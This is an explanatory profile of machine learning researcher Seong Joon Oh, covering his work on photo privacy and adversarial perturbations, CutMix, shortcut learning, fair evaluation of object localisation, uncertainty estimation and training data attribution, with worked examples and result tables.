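# Seong Joon Oh: career and work in trustworthy machine learning

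## Doctoral work on privacy in photographs, to 2018

Seong Joon Oh is a machine learning researcher who works on making learned models reliable outside the laboratory. According to his research group's website, he received a BA in mathematics from the University of Cambridge in 2013 as a Wrangler, Cambridge's old title for a student with first-class honours in the third year of the mathematics course, and a Master of Mathematics with Distinction in 2014. He completed a doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, Germany, in 2018, then spent three and a half years as a research scientist at NAVER AI Lab, part of the South Korean internet company NAVER. In 2022 he became a professor at the University of Tübingen and began to lead the Scalable Trustworthy AI group (STAI). He and the group moved in 2026 to KAIST, a science and technology university in South Korea, where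 he is an associate professor.

Developers train a face recogniser on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They start with a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and with training data, such as photos labelled with the name of the person in each. A second function, the loss, measures the gap between the model's answers and the right ones as a single number. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient, computed with calculus, gives that direction. A neural network is a model made of many simple layers. A classifier is a model that picks one answer from a fixed list, usually by scoring each option and choosing the highest.

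Much of machine learning theory assumes that a model will be used on data from the same source as its training data, but in practice that is often untrue. Trustworthy machine learning is research on making models reliable outside the laboratory. Oh's later course on the subject divides it into generalisation (whether a model still works on unfamiliar data), explainability (whether people can find out why it gave an answer) and uncertainty (whether its confidence matches how often it is right).

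### The thesis

Oh (2018), in *Image Manipulation against Learned Models*, studied what deliberate changes to the input can achieve, for privacy and for security, against a model that is already in use. Two of his opening examples are a parent who blurs her infant son's face before posting a photo, and a terrorist who puts a pattern on a signpost to steer self-driving cars into pedestrians. Oh treated each as a "data manipulator" with a goal, a limited set of possible changes and some knowledge of the target model.

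Bernt Schiele and Mario Fritz advised the thesis, which Oh defended on 6 August 2018. The outside reviewers, Vitaly Shmatikov and Serge Belongie, had worked with Michael Wilber to measure how much blurring and similar techniques reduce the accuracy of face detection on Facebook. The three had argued that where detection fails, identification must fail too. Oh disagreed in the thesis, pointing out that a blurred patch is itself easy to detect, and that a system that has found the patch can use the rest of the picture to identify the person.

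That disagreement stems from the difference between hiding a face and hiding an identity. This work defines privacy narrowly, as the extent to which automatic systems fail to identify a person in a photo, so an error rate can measure it. The definition doesn't cover recognition by friends who would know the person anyway. Under this definition, blurring a face may protect nothing, because the person's hair, build, clothes, companions and surroundings remain visible.

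### Recognising people without their faces

To find out how much those other cues reveal, the Saarbrücken researchers built a recogniser in 2015 that combined evidence from the head, the body and the scene. It could often identify people from behind. In *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (2016), Oh, Benenson and colleagues extended it and tested it on people whose heads they had hidden.

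Their photos came from PIPA (People In Photo Albums), a dataset of about 40,000 Flickr photos showing about 2,000 people. The test portion holds some 13,000 appearances of about 600 people. Half of these appearances carried name tags, as in a social media account, and the system had to name the people in the other half. Oh and colleagues varied the number of tagged photos per person, from an average of 1.25 up to 10. They left heads visible, blurred them in the style of YouTube's face blur, or covered them with black or white. They also varied how many of a person's heads they hid, and whether the tagged and untagged photos came from the same event or from different days, when clothes and setting had changed.

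The system used neural networks to turn the head, body and scene into lists of numbers, and trained a simple classifier for each person on the tagged photos. The researchers trained a separate version of the networks for each kind of covering, using heads hidden in that way. Another network estimated whether two figures in the same album were the same person. The system then chose the names that best fitted both kinds of evidence across the whole album, so a visible head in one photo could reveal whose head was hidden in another.

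The table shows accuracy on the test photos. The bottom row is the chance level, the accuracy of always guessing the most common person, calculated from the multiples of chance that Oh and colleagues report.

| | Same event | Different days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tagged photos per person, heads visible | 86.4% | 51.1% |
| 10 tagged photos per person, all heads blacked out | 71.3% | 23.9% |
| 1.25 tagged photos per person, heads visible | 56.8% | 31.9% |
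| Chance | about 0.8% | about 2% |

Blacking out every head lowered the system's accuracy by only 15 points when the photos came from one event. Accuracy fell much more when the photos came from different days, though it was still twelve times the chance level. The system identified people with blacked-out heads at the same event more often (71.3%) than people with visible heads on another day (51.1%). Oh and colleagues concluded that keeping tagged photos of the same event offline protects a user better than blacking out heads.

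Blurring protected less than a solid block of black or white. On separate validation photos, which the researchers used to tune the system, training on blurred heads raised the single-person classifier's accuracy on such heads from 23.5% to 28.8% across different days. Hiding one head and leaving the others visible protected even less. In that case, the album step raised accuracy from 15% to 39%, again on validation photos from different days.

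In these tests, the recogniser was given the position of each head, and the right answer was always one of a few hundred tagged people, which is far easier than searching a whole social network. But it used only pixels. Dates, locations and comments would have helped it, so Oh and colleagues called their results a lower bound on the loss of privacy.

The finding still holds, although the networks of 2016 are long obsolete. *ReGenHuman* (2026), a paper on anonymising video, notes that current systems link people by clothing, tattoos and background even when the face is completely hidden. *Privacy Blur* (2025) presents an attack that approximately reverses the blur applied by standard image software.

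### A game between user and recogniser

The thesis offers users two alternatives to covering the head, which is ugly and works badly. One, from a 2018 paper led by Qianru Sun, replaces the head with a computer-generated head of a person who doesn't exist. The other is an adversarial perturbation, a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a model give a wrong answer.

Such a perturbation changes a photo's pixels to raise the model's loss while the parameters stay fixed, whereas training changes the parameters to lower the loss on fixed photos. If *x* is the photo, *y* the correct name, *f* the model and *L* the loss, the user looks for a change *t* that makes *L*(*f*(*x* + *t*), *y*) as large as possible while keeping the overall size of *t* under a limit, low enough that people hardly notice. In *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection*, Oh, Fritz and Schiele (2017)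 tested this on a recogniser that correctly named 87.8% of people in unaltered photos. Its accuracy stayed at 84% or higher with noise, blur or an eye bar of the same overall size, but fell to zero with the best perturbations.

Recognition does not stay at zero once the photo is processed. DeepFool, an existing method, stops changing the photo as soon as the model errs. Resizing the result and rounding its pixel values, as one must to save an ordinary image file, brought recognition back to 51.8%. The researchers' method, GAMAN, keeps changing the photo towards the most likely wrong name after the model has failed, and held recognition to 4.0% after the same step. Whoever runs the recogniser can also blur the incoming photo slightly to remove the perturbation, which raised the figure to 22.2%. The user can prepare for that by computing the perturbation through a blur, which lowered it to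 5.8%, so each side's best choice depends on the other's.

Oh and colleagues modelled this as a two-player game. The user picks one of six perturbations: plain GAMAN, or a version prepared against shifting, noise, blurring, cropping or all four. The recogniser picks one of six treatments of the photo: basic resizing and rounding, either alone or combined with one or all of those four operations. Each player knows the other's list but not the other's pick. The recogniser's payoff is the share of people it names correctly and the user's payoff is the rest, so one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in games of this kind each player has a best way of choosing at random, which guarantees a minimum average payoff whatever the opponent does.

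This illustration reduces the game to two choices for each player. The percentages come from the experiment, and each is the share of people the recogniser identifies correctly.

| | Recogniser adds noise | Recogniser blurs |
|---|---|---|
| User prepares against blur | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| User prepares against everything | 5.2% | 9.5% |

A user who always prepares against blur risks 8.6%, because the recogniser can add noise. A user who always prepares against everything risks 9.5%. If the user instead prepares against blur with probability *q* and against everything otherwise, a recogniser that adds noise scores 8.6*q* + 5.2(1 − *q*), and one that blurs scores 5.8*q* + 9.5(1 − *q*). The recogniser would use whichever method scored higher, so the user makes the two scores equal by setting *q* = 4.3/7.1, or about 0.61. Both scores are then about 7.3%.

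The full game, with six choices for each player, has the same solution because neither player gains from any of the other options. A user who picks between the two perturbations at random, in a 61 to 39 ratio, is therefore guaranteed that the recogniser will correctly name at most 7.3% of people on average, compared with 87.8% without any perturbation.

The guarantee applies to the average over the test photos and the user's random choices, not to any single photo. It also holds only for the treatments on the list. Oh and colleagues showed that a user who doesn't know about the noise treatment always prepares against blur, expecting 5.8% at worst but getting 8.6%. Judging from the experiments, I think the assumption that both sides work with one fixed, known model is more restrictive.

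The recogniser's owner is not allowed to retrain it on perturbed photos, although the researchers retrained their own system on altered photos in 2016. The photos were also cropped to the head, so the recogniser could not use the body or the album, which had helped greatly to identify people in the earlier experiments.

### What a black box gives away

A user needs the model's gradient to compute a perturbation directly. Many deployed recognisers are black boxes, meaning that outsiders can query them but can't see their design or parameters, and so can't get the gradient. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) examined how much of a model's hidden design an outsider can infer from its answers alone. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2018. The computer science bibliography dblp also lists a preprint titled "Whitening Black-Box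 Neural Networks".

The researchers worked mainly with small classifiers of handwritten digits, because they wanted thousands and each takes about five minutes to train. The classifiers differed in twelve attributes, including the number of layers, the training algorithm and the portion of the training data used. They then trained another model to infer these attributes from a classifier's outputs for 100 images. This model was right 80.1% of the time on average for classifiers outside its training data, compared with 34.9% by chance. Some of the attributes it inferred best were surprising, such as which portion of the data a classifier was trained on, which it identified 95.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance.

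Those answers included a score for every digit. When the researchers used ordinary test images and kept only the top digit, average accuracy fell to 39.5%, not far above chance, though specially designed images raised it to 52.7%. A service that returns only its best guess therefore reveals much less, at least to these methods.

Because digit classifiers are toy models, Oh and colleagues also studied 19 publicly available photo classifiers from five design families. From 100 of a classifier's answers, they could identify its family 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Inferring the family made attacks modestly more effective. Perturbations aimed at the inferred family caused errors on 85.7% of images, compared with 82.2% for perturbations aimed at several families at once and 100% for those made with complete knowledge of the model.

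### Protection and attack

Published methods for protecting photos by perturbation report success rates above 90% against black-box recognisers. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found that such figures come from unrealistic tests. When they put protected photos through the face detection, alignment and cropping of a deployed system, the success of a standard perturbation against three recent recognisers fell from 40.9% to 1.9%. A redesign raised it to 47.3% by computing the perturbation through the processing it will have to survive, the same principle as the 2017 preparation against blur. Protection can also weaken over time, because a posted photo keeps its old perturbation while companies update their recognisers. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) describes protection that became unreliable against commercial services for this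 reason.

This is bad news for a user but progress for anyone who depends on a model being hard to fool. Oh recognized the conflict, writing in his thesis that "data manipulation is a double edged sword", but he declined to settle the ethics. He argued that the research was still worth doing because nobody can practically stop people from manipulating data, so it is better to understand both the threats and the opportunities.

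The parent and the terrorist in Oh's opening examples are solving the same mathematical problem, so the conflict goes deeper than a choice between good and bad users. In the abstract for his defence, published in the Max-Planck-Institut für Informatik's event notice *Image Manipulation against Learned Models* (2018), Oh described a "duality" of user privacy and model security. In the game, the 7.3% recognition rate that is a ceiling for the user is also a floor for the recogniser, which can secure it by adding noise 52% of the time and blurring 48% of the time. If the recogniser is replaced by a self-driving car's sign reader, the user becomes the attacker and the floor becomes a safety guarantee. A defence that helps the car read a doctored signpost can also help a recogniser identify somebody who has tried to hide.

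## Robust training and fair evaluation at NAVER, 2018 to 2022

Oh's thesis dealt with people who deliberately alter a model's input, but at NAVER Oh worked mostly on unintended failures. For example, a model may receive out-of-distribution data, which differs systematically from its training data, because the world is more varied than the photos its developers collected.

NAVER, best known for its search engine, called its artificial intelligence division Clova. Oh's affiliation on his papers from 2019 and 2020 was Clova AI Research, on some of them through LINE Plus, a company in the same group. By 2021 his affiliation was NAVER AI Lab. The lab lists research in its job advertisement on recognising images, video and audio, on generative models and on learning from incomplete labels. Besides the work described below, Oh contributed to papers on reading text in photos, evaluating image generators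 and speeding up training.

Two colleagues, Sanghyuk Chun and Sangdoo Yun, shared much of this work. Chun joined NAVER in February 2018 after building recommendation systems at the internet company Kakao. Chun's CV, *Sanghyuk Chun* (2023), lists the role of technical leader at the lab in 2020 and 2021. Chun is now a lead research scientist there. Yun completed a doctorate in computer vision at Seoul National University in 2017, worked at Clova AI Research, and is now a research director at the lab, according to Yun's website, *Sangdoo Yun*.

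Up to May 2025, dblp lists 12 works by Oh and Chun and 17 by Oh and Yun. Both counts include seven works by all three. The work with Chun includes probabilistic embeddings for matching images with text. Oh and Yun continued to collaborate after Oh left NAVER, and dblp's *Sangdoo Yun* lists 22 joint works by April 2026, several of them on privacy in language models.

### CutMix

An image classifier often learns to recognise a dog by its head, because the head is enough for most training photos, and makes little use of the legs or belly. Cutout, an earlier remedy, blanks out a random patch of each training photo so that the network has to learn from the rest, but the network learns nothing from the blank patch. Mixup overlays two whole photos, which makes unnatural pictures, and mixes their labels in the same proportion. *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) combined the two ideas by cutting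 a box out of one photo, pasting it into another and mixing the labels by area. Yun led the project, and Oh contributed as one of six authors, listed third on the preprint and fourth in the conference proceedings.

Let *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub> be two training photos of width *W* and height *H*, with labels *y*<sub>A</sub> and *y*<sub>B</sub>. The method draws a mixing weight λ at random between 0 and 1 and places a box at random. A mask *M* is 0 inside the box and 1 outside it. The new photo and label are

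*x* = *M* ⊙ *x*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *M*) ⊙ *x*<sub>B</sub>

*y* = λ*y*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − λ)*y*<sub>B</sub>

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The box measures *W*√(1 − λ) by *H*√(1 − λ), so it covers a share 1 − λ of the picture. Take a photo of 224 by 224 pixels and λ = 0.75. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so the box is 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the area. If A shows a dog and B a cat, the label becomes 75% dog and 25% cat.

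On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photos in 100 classes, CutMix lowered a network's error from 16.45% to 14.47%, and most of that improvement depended on the mixed labels. When Yun and colleagues gave each mixed photo only the label of its larger part, the error was 15.89%.

Their main test trained ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.2 million training photos in 1,000 classes. The network's error was 23.68% with ordinary training, 22.93% with Cutout, 22.58% with Mixup and 21.40% with CutMix. CutMix's improvement of 2.28 points over ordinary training was slightly larger than what others had achieved by making the network three times as deep. Yun and colleagues reported each network's best score during training, which makes all four error rates look lower but probably doesn't change their order much.

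CutMix also made networks less overconfident about unfamiliar images. The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-100, set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, and tested it on images from seven other sources. The threshold rejected 26.3% of these out-of-distribution images after ordinary training and 69.0% after CutMix. It rejected only 11.8% after Mixup, so mixing labels alone does not produce the benefit.

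The CutMix paper appeared as an oral presentation at ICCV in 2019. By 2022, Yun, the method's inventor, was describing mixing methods such as Mixup and CutMix as a "de facto strategy".

### Shortcuts

A network that uses more of the photo may still use the wrong part. Many photos of frogs show swamps, and a network can learn to answer "frog" when it detects a swamp. The swamp is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the network is supposed to recognize. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues discuss the problem at length in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

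An ordinary error, such as confusing two similar species, lowers a model's score on test photos from the same source as the training photos. A shortcut, such as identifying frogs by the swamps around them, can raise that score because the frogs in the test photos sit in swamps too. The problem appears only when frogs and swamps no longer occur together, and the model then gets many answers wrong at once.

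One remedy is to collect photos of frogs in deserts, which is expensive. Another is to label the shortcut in every photo and train the network to ignore it, but nobody can list every texture that might be a shortcut. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReBias, a method that avoids both problems. Hyojin Bahng of Korea University was first author, and Oh was last and corresponding author, the usual position of a supervisor in this field.

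ReBias uses a second network that can see little except the shortcut. If the suspected shortcut is texture, the second network, *g*, sees patches only 43 pixels wide, too small to show an object's overall shape, while the main network, *f*, can take in areas 435 pixels wide. The two train in alternation on

min<sub>*f*</sub> { *L*(*f*) + max<sub>*g*</sub> [ HSIC(*f*, *g*) − *L*(*g*) ] }

Here *L* is the ordinary loss. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly the two networks' features depend on each other, and is zero when they are statistically independent. The inner part trains *g* to do the task as well as its restricted view allows, while matching *f* as closely as possible. The outer part trains *f* to do the task in a way that *g* cannot match.

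Bahng and colleagues coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits so that they could control the strength of the shortcut. Each digit had its own colour in most training images and another colour in the rest. They then tested the networks on digits with randomly coloured backgrounds, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. Their method uses a biased model, as does the earlier method RUBi.

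| Training digits in their usual colour | Ordinary training | RUBi | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 13.7% | 22.7% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 43.0% | 64.2% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 90.4% | 76.0% |
| 99.0% | 89.1% | 93.6% | 88.1% |

On test digits with the usual colours, ordinary training scored 100% in every row, including the one where it had learned almost nothing about digits. ReBias helped most when the shortcut was nearly perfect. In the last row, about 600 of the 60,000 training images had digits in unusual colours, and those were enough for ordinary training to match ReBias.

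A reproduction of the experiment, *RC2020 Report* (2021), found the same limit. ReBias did better than ordinary training at 99.5% and above, but no better at the weaker settings, down to 85%. At 99.7%, ReBias raised accuracy from 48.55% to 61.99%, a smaller gain than in the original experiment.

ReBias produced modest gains on realistic data. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 88.8% to 90.5% on a measure that gives more weight to unusual combinations of texture and object. For video, the researchers trained on ordinary clips, in which the scenery often reveals the action, and tested on mime artists performing without props or setting. ReBias raised accuracy on this test from 18.9% to 22.4%. To use the method, researchers must also suspect the right kind of shortcut and be able to build a network that relies only on it.

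### Which shortcut a network learns

In Bahng and colleagues' work, the shortcut was colour, which was easy to learn and nearly always predicted the correct label. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Luca Scimeca, Oh and colleagues studied what happens when several features predict the label equally well. Scimeca and Oh were joint first authors.

Their training pictures showed simple shapes in three classes. Colour, shape, size and orientation each matched the class, so any one of them was enough for a perfect score. The test pictures combined features from different classes. For example, if small objects belong to class 1, triangles to class 2 and blue objects to class 3, the class a network assigns to a small blue triangle shows which feature it relies on.

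The researchers trained three very different kinds of network, ten times each from random starting points, and all of them classified the test pictures by colour with accuracy near 100%. Two of the three kinds ignored the other features altogether. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied on size instead.

They repeated the test on photos of faces, with age, gender and ethnicity as the features. Networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The pattern was weaker than with the shapes, and none of the three features fully explained the networks' answers, so some unlabelled feature probably influenced them too. Scimeca and colleagues attribute the result to skin colour, which is plausible given the first experiment, but they tested ethnicity labels, not skin colour itself. Either way, a model may depend on ethnicity even if its developer never mentions it.

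Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that carries it out. Nobody can compute this in general, so they substituted the size of the smallest network that could learn to sort the training pictures by a given feature with less than 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. Earlier theoretical work had argued that, if one sets a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a particular function *f* is at most about

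2<sup>−*aK*(*f*) + *b*</sup>

where *K*(*f*) is the function's complexity and *a* > 0 and *b* are constants. Simple rules therefore fill far more of the space of possible parameters than complex ones, and training is more likely to end at one of them.

To check this, the researchers took networks that already relied on one feature, shifted their parameters by varying amounts and retrained them. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large shifts, while those that had used shape, size or orientation drifted towards colour. As predicted, colour networks could be shifted furthest before they changed features, and orientation networks least. Shape networks could be shifted further than size networks, which does not follow from the complexity figures. The explanation is credible, but it rests mainly on the ranking of four features in one set of artificial pictures.

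More data of the same kind would not show which rule the developer wants, because every picture in such a training set fits both "sort by colour" and "sort by shape". That information has to come from another source.

### Locating objects without location labels

The same gap undermined a line of research on finding objects in photos. Drawing a box around every object in a training set is slow and expensive. Weakly supervised object localisation aims to avoid this by training a network only on labels for whole images, such as "duck", and then having it mark where the duck is. The standard method, class activation mapping (CAM), dates from 2016. It makes a heat map of how strongly each region of a photo contributes to the classifier's answer, then draws a box around the area above a threshold.

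CAM tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as the head. Researchers later designed methods to spread the heat map over the whole object, and they reported large gains. The share of images with both the class and the box right rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on a benchmark of bird photos, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (CVPR 2020), Junsuk Choe, Oh and colleagues concluded that this progress was illusory. Choe and Oh were equal first authors.

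Choe and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that image labels alone may not determine where an object is. Suppose that 80% of patches of water in the training photos come from photos labelled "duck", but only 50% of patches of webbed feet do, because geese have them too. A perfect classifier then gives water a score of 0.8 and feet a score of 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 or lower counts the water as part of the duck, and a higher one cuts off the feet. More training photos would not help because the scores are already correct. Choe's team proved that a perfect threshold exists only if every part of the object scores at least as high as every part of the background.

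Published methods had nevertheless produced good boxes, which Choe and colleagues attributed partly to the use of location labels during tuning. Developers must choose settings for each method, including the threshold. One team had set the threshold by "observing a few qualitative results". Several had compared settings on the test photos, whose true boxes they knew. Choe and Hyunjung Shim, who also co-wrote the critique, had done this in a 2019 paper on a method called ADL.

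For a fair comparison, Choe and colleagues gave every method the same small set of photos with known object locations, separate from the test photos, and tried 30 random combinations of settings for each. They scored each method at its own best threshold, counting a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the area the two covered together. For OpenImages, a new benchmark with exact outlines, they scored pixels instead. The table shows averages over three network designs, with later methods given as differences from CAM in percentage points.

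| | Birds | ImageNet | OpenImages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 68.8% | 63.5% | 59.1% | 63.8% |
| Hide-and-Seek | +1.9 | −0.1 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| ACoL | −0.6 | −1.4 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SPG | −2.8 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| ADL | +2.0 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| CutMix | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Network trained directly on the located photos | 92.0% | 66.3% | 68.7% | 75.7% |
| Always marking the centre | 59.7% | 52.5% | 45.8% | 52.3% |

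Four years of work had added at most 0.2 points on average, and the authors' own methods did no better than the others. The 2019 paper on CutMix had reported a gain of 5.4 points on birds with ResNet-50, but in the new test CutMix lowered that network's score by 5.4 points. The earlier measure also required the network to predict the right class, but a real improvement in localisation should have raised both scores.

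The second-to-last row shows a bigger problem for the field than the failure of any one method. Researchers who have a few photos per class with the object's location marked get better results by training on them than by using them to choose settings. Training on one or two such photos per class was enough to beat CAM on the birds and OpenImages, while ImageNet required eight to ten.

Choe and colleagues had scored each network at its best point in training, but they later came to think these peaks were mostly noise and advised others to use the final network. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the paper, reached the same conclusion about progress since CAM. A leading computer vision journal published it in 2023.

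The main published objection is that the new rules still allow the use of too much information. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) credit the protocol with large improvements but call it "somewhat unrealistic". For ImageNet, it requires hand-drawn boxes on 10,000 photos, which a user of these methods would not have, and it uses the test photos to pick the threshold. They propose using boxes generated by existing software instead, and report that settings chosen this way work nearly as well as those chosen with hand-drawn boxes.

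Their results support the theoretical argument, because accuracy fell sharply when they chose settings using image labels alone. Their substitutes do not always avoid human location labels, since one of the three box generators they tried was trained on hand-drawn boxes.

Choe and colleagues had also suggested adding photos of the misleading background without the object, such as water without ducks. Oh, Yun and others tried this in 2022 on the related task of outlining objects, using photos of railway tracks without trains. Yun reports a large improvement from a small number of such photos.

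## Uncertainty and training data attribution at Tübingen, 2022 to 2026

The studies at NAVER mostly judged models by their accuracy on unfamiliar data. At the University of Tübingen, Oh's group went on to study whether a model's confidence helps predict its errors and which training examples produced a given answer.

Oh held a W2 professorship, the middle of three pay grades for professors at German universities. W1 is for junior professors on fixed terms, W2 for established professors and W3 for most holders of full chairs. Oh (2024) describes the role as independent group leader at the Tübingen AI Center, which the university runs jointly with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. An independent group leader chooses the group's topics and students without answering to a senior chair.

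On their Tübingen-era website, members of the Scalable Trustworthy AI group explain that its name reflects their aim of finding solutions that work and that others can deploy at scale. The group's early doctoral students were Elisa Nguyen, Elif Akata and Arnas Uselis, and Michael Kirchhof was a collaborating student. The group advertised a two-year research post to collect "annotation byproducts", the mouse traces, gaze patterns and corrections that people produce while labelling data.

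Oh's course on trustworthy machine learning first ran in the winter of 2022 to 2023. It grew into a textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), which Oh wrote with Bálint Mucsányi, Kirchhof, Nguyen and Alexander Rubinstein.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from an ambiguous input. A handwritten digit may look like either a 1 or a 7, and no amount of training data will settle which one the writer meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A classifier trained only on European birds has this kind of uncertainty about a toucan, and training it on photos of toucans would reduce it. A developer who mistakes aleatoric uncertainty for epistemic may pay for extra data that cannot help.

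Oh had worked on uncertainty since 2018. Many systems turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. Even an ambiguous image then gets one exact position. Oh and researchers at Google proposed representing each image by a probability distribution, which can spread out when the image is ambiguous. Oh and Chun later applied the idea to matching photos with captions, where one photo fits many captions and one caption fits many photos.

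At Tübingen, Kirchhof and Mucsányi worked with Oh and Enkelejda Kasneci on *URL* (2023), which tested whether uncertainty estimates carry over to new data. They trained eleven methods on ImageNet and tested them on eight other datasets. Methods that estimated the uncertainty of the embedding itself, or predicted the model's loss directly, beat those that relied on the probabilities of the original classes, but none solved the problem. A workshop version won a best student paper prize at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence, and the full paper appeared at NeurIPS 2023, one of the field's main conferences. The paper became a chapter of Kirchhof's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (2024).

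Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, then tested whether any method can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A common approach is to train several versions of a classifier and compare their predictions. If *M* versions give the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*M*</sub>, with average *p̄*, then

*H*(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σ *H*(*p*<sub>*m*</sub>) + *I*

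*H* is entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads over the options. It is 0 bits when the prediction is certain and 1 bit when it is split evenly between two options. The average entropy of the versions' predictions is the aleatoric estimate, and the remainder *I*, which measures how much the versions disagree, is the epistemic estimate. Suppose two versions both rate a photo 50% cat and 50% dog. The total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one version is instead certain of a cat and the other of a dog, their average is still 50–50 and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

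The two estimates rose and fell together on real photos. Mucsányi and colleagues tested 19 methods, 12 of which allow this split. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for all 12, where 1 would mean that both ranked the photos identically. Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has relatively few ambiguous photos, so models also know less about them. Using a related formula, the researchers estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

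Combining two unrelated methods worked better. The Mahalanobis method measures how far a photo's embedding lies from those of the training photos. Its scores correlated at only 0.15 with the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier's predictions. It was also the best method at detecting corrupted photos, but it was the only one trained on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and its lead vanished when the researchers made the corruptions more severe.

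NeurIPS selected the paper as a spotlight. Its results show that a ranking of methods on a small benchmark may not hold on a larger one. On nine of 13 tasks, the ranking on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photos in ten classes, differed substantially from the ranking on ImageNet.

### What one training example contributes

An uncertainty estimate can flag a doubtful answer but doesn't explain it. Training data attribution (TDA) tries to explain an output by estimating how much each training example contributed to it. In the textbook's example, a language model prints what looks like somebody's home address, and an auditor would want to find where in the training data it came from.

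The standard definition imagines leaving one example out. Let *z* be a test example and *z*<sub>*j*</sub> a training example. Let *θ* be the model's parameters after training on everything, and *θ*<sub>∖*j*</sub> the parameters after retraining without *z*<sub>*j*</sub>. The attribution score is the change in the loss *L* on the test example:

*τ*(*z*<sub>*j*</sub>, *z*) = *L*(*z*; *θ*<sub>∖*j*</sub>) − *L*(*z*; *θ*)

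The score is positive if the loss rises without the example, which means the example helped, and negative if the example did harm.

Computing every score this way requires one retraining per training example. Most researchers therefore approximate the scores from gradients. If the gradients for two examples point in similar directions, a training step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other. Grad-Dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the products. Grad-Cos first scales both gradients to the same length, so only their directions matter. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, also correct for the curvature of the loss.

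Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) identified a problem with the definition in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. Training starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order, so the same data can produce many different models. Bayesian statistics describes an unknown quantity by a probability distribution, and the researchers treated the trained model this way. The attribution score then also has a distribution, with an average and a spread.

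An invented example shows why the spread matters. A classifier mistakes a van for an ambulance, and its developer wants to know whether a particular training photo helped or harmed. The developer trains the model from ten random starts, five with the photo and five without, and records the loss on the van each time.

| | Loss in five trainings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| With the photo | 0.41, 0.44, 0.50, 0.58, 0.62 | 0.51 |
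| Without the photo | 0.43, 0.47, 0.54, 0.55, 0.66 | 0.53 |

The average score is 0.53 − 0.51 = +0.02, which suggests that the photo helped, but the loss typically varies by about 0.09 from one training to the next, over four times the effect. A developer who trained only one model of each kind could get any of 25 pairs, and in 11 of them the loss is lower without the photo, so the sign of a single score is little better than chance. The average is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.06. Reducing that to 0.01, half the effect, would take about 160 trainings with the photo and 160 without.

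Nguyen and colleagues measured this noise on two small training sets, one of 150 handwritten digits from three classes and one of 500 photos from CIFAR-10. The sets were small enough for them to remove each example in turn. They scored every pair of training and test examples, 135,000 for the digits and 250,000 for the photos, whereas Koh and Liang had checked their estimates against retraining for a single test example.

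For each version of the training data, the researchers collected 50 models by saving five snapshots late in each of ten training runs. They used a t-test to compare each average score with its spread. The test gives a p-value, the probability of an effect at least this large if the example had no influence. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. The table shows average p-values for a two-layer network.

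| | Digits | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Actual retraining, random starts | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Actual retraining, fixed start, random data order | 0.025 | 0.487 |
| Influence functions, random starts | 0.352 | 0.575 |
| Grad-Dot, random starts | 0.363 | 0.587 |
| Grad-Cos, random starts | 0.003 | 0.356 |

Varying the initial weights caused more noise than varying the order of the data. Larger models were also noisier. With fixed initial weights, the average p-value for retraining on digits rose from 0.025 with two layers to 0.370 with three, and to 0.786 with a vision transformer, a more complex design. Nguyen and colleagues considered Grad-Cos, the method that looks most reliable, overconfident because its scores varied much less than the effects they are supposed to estimate.

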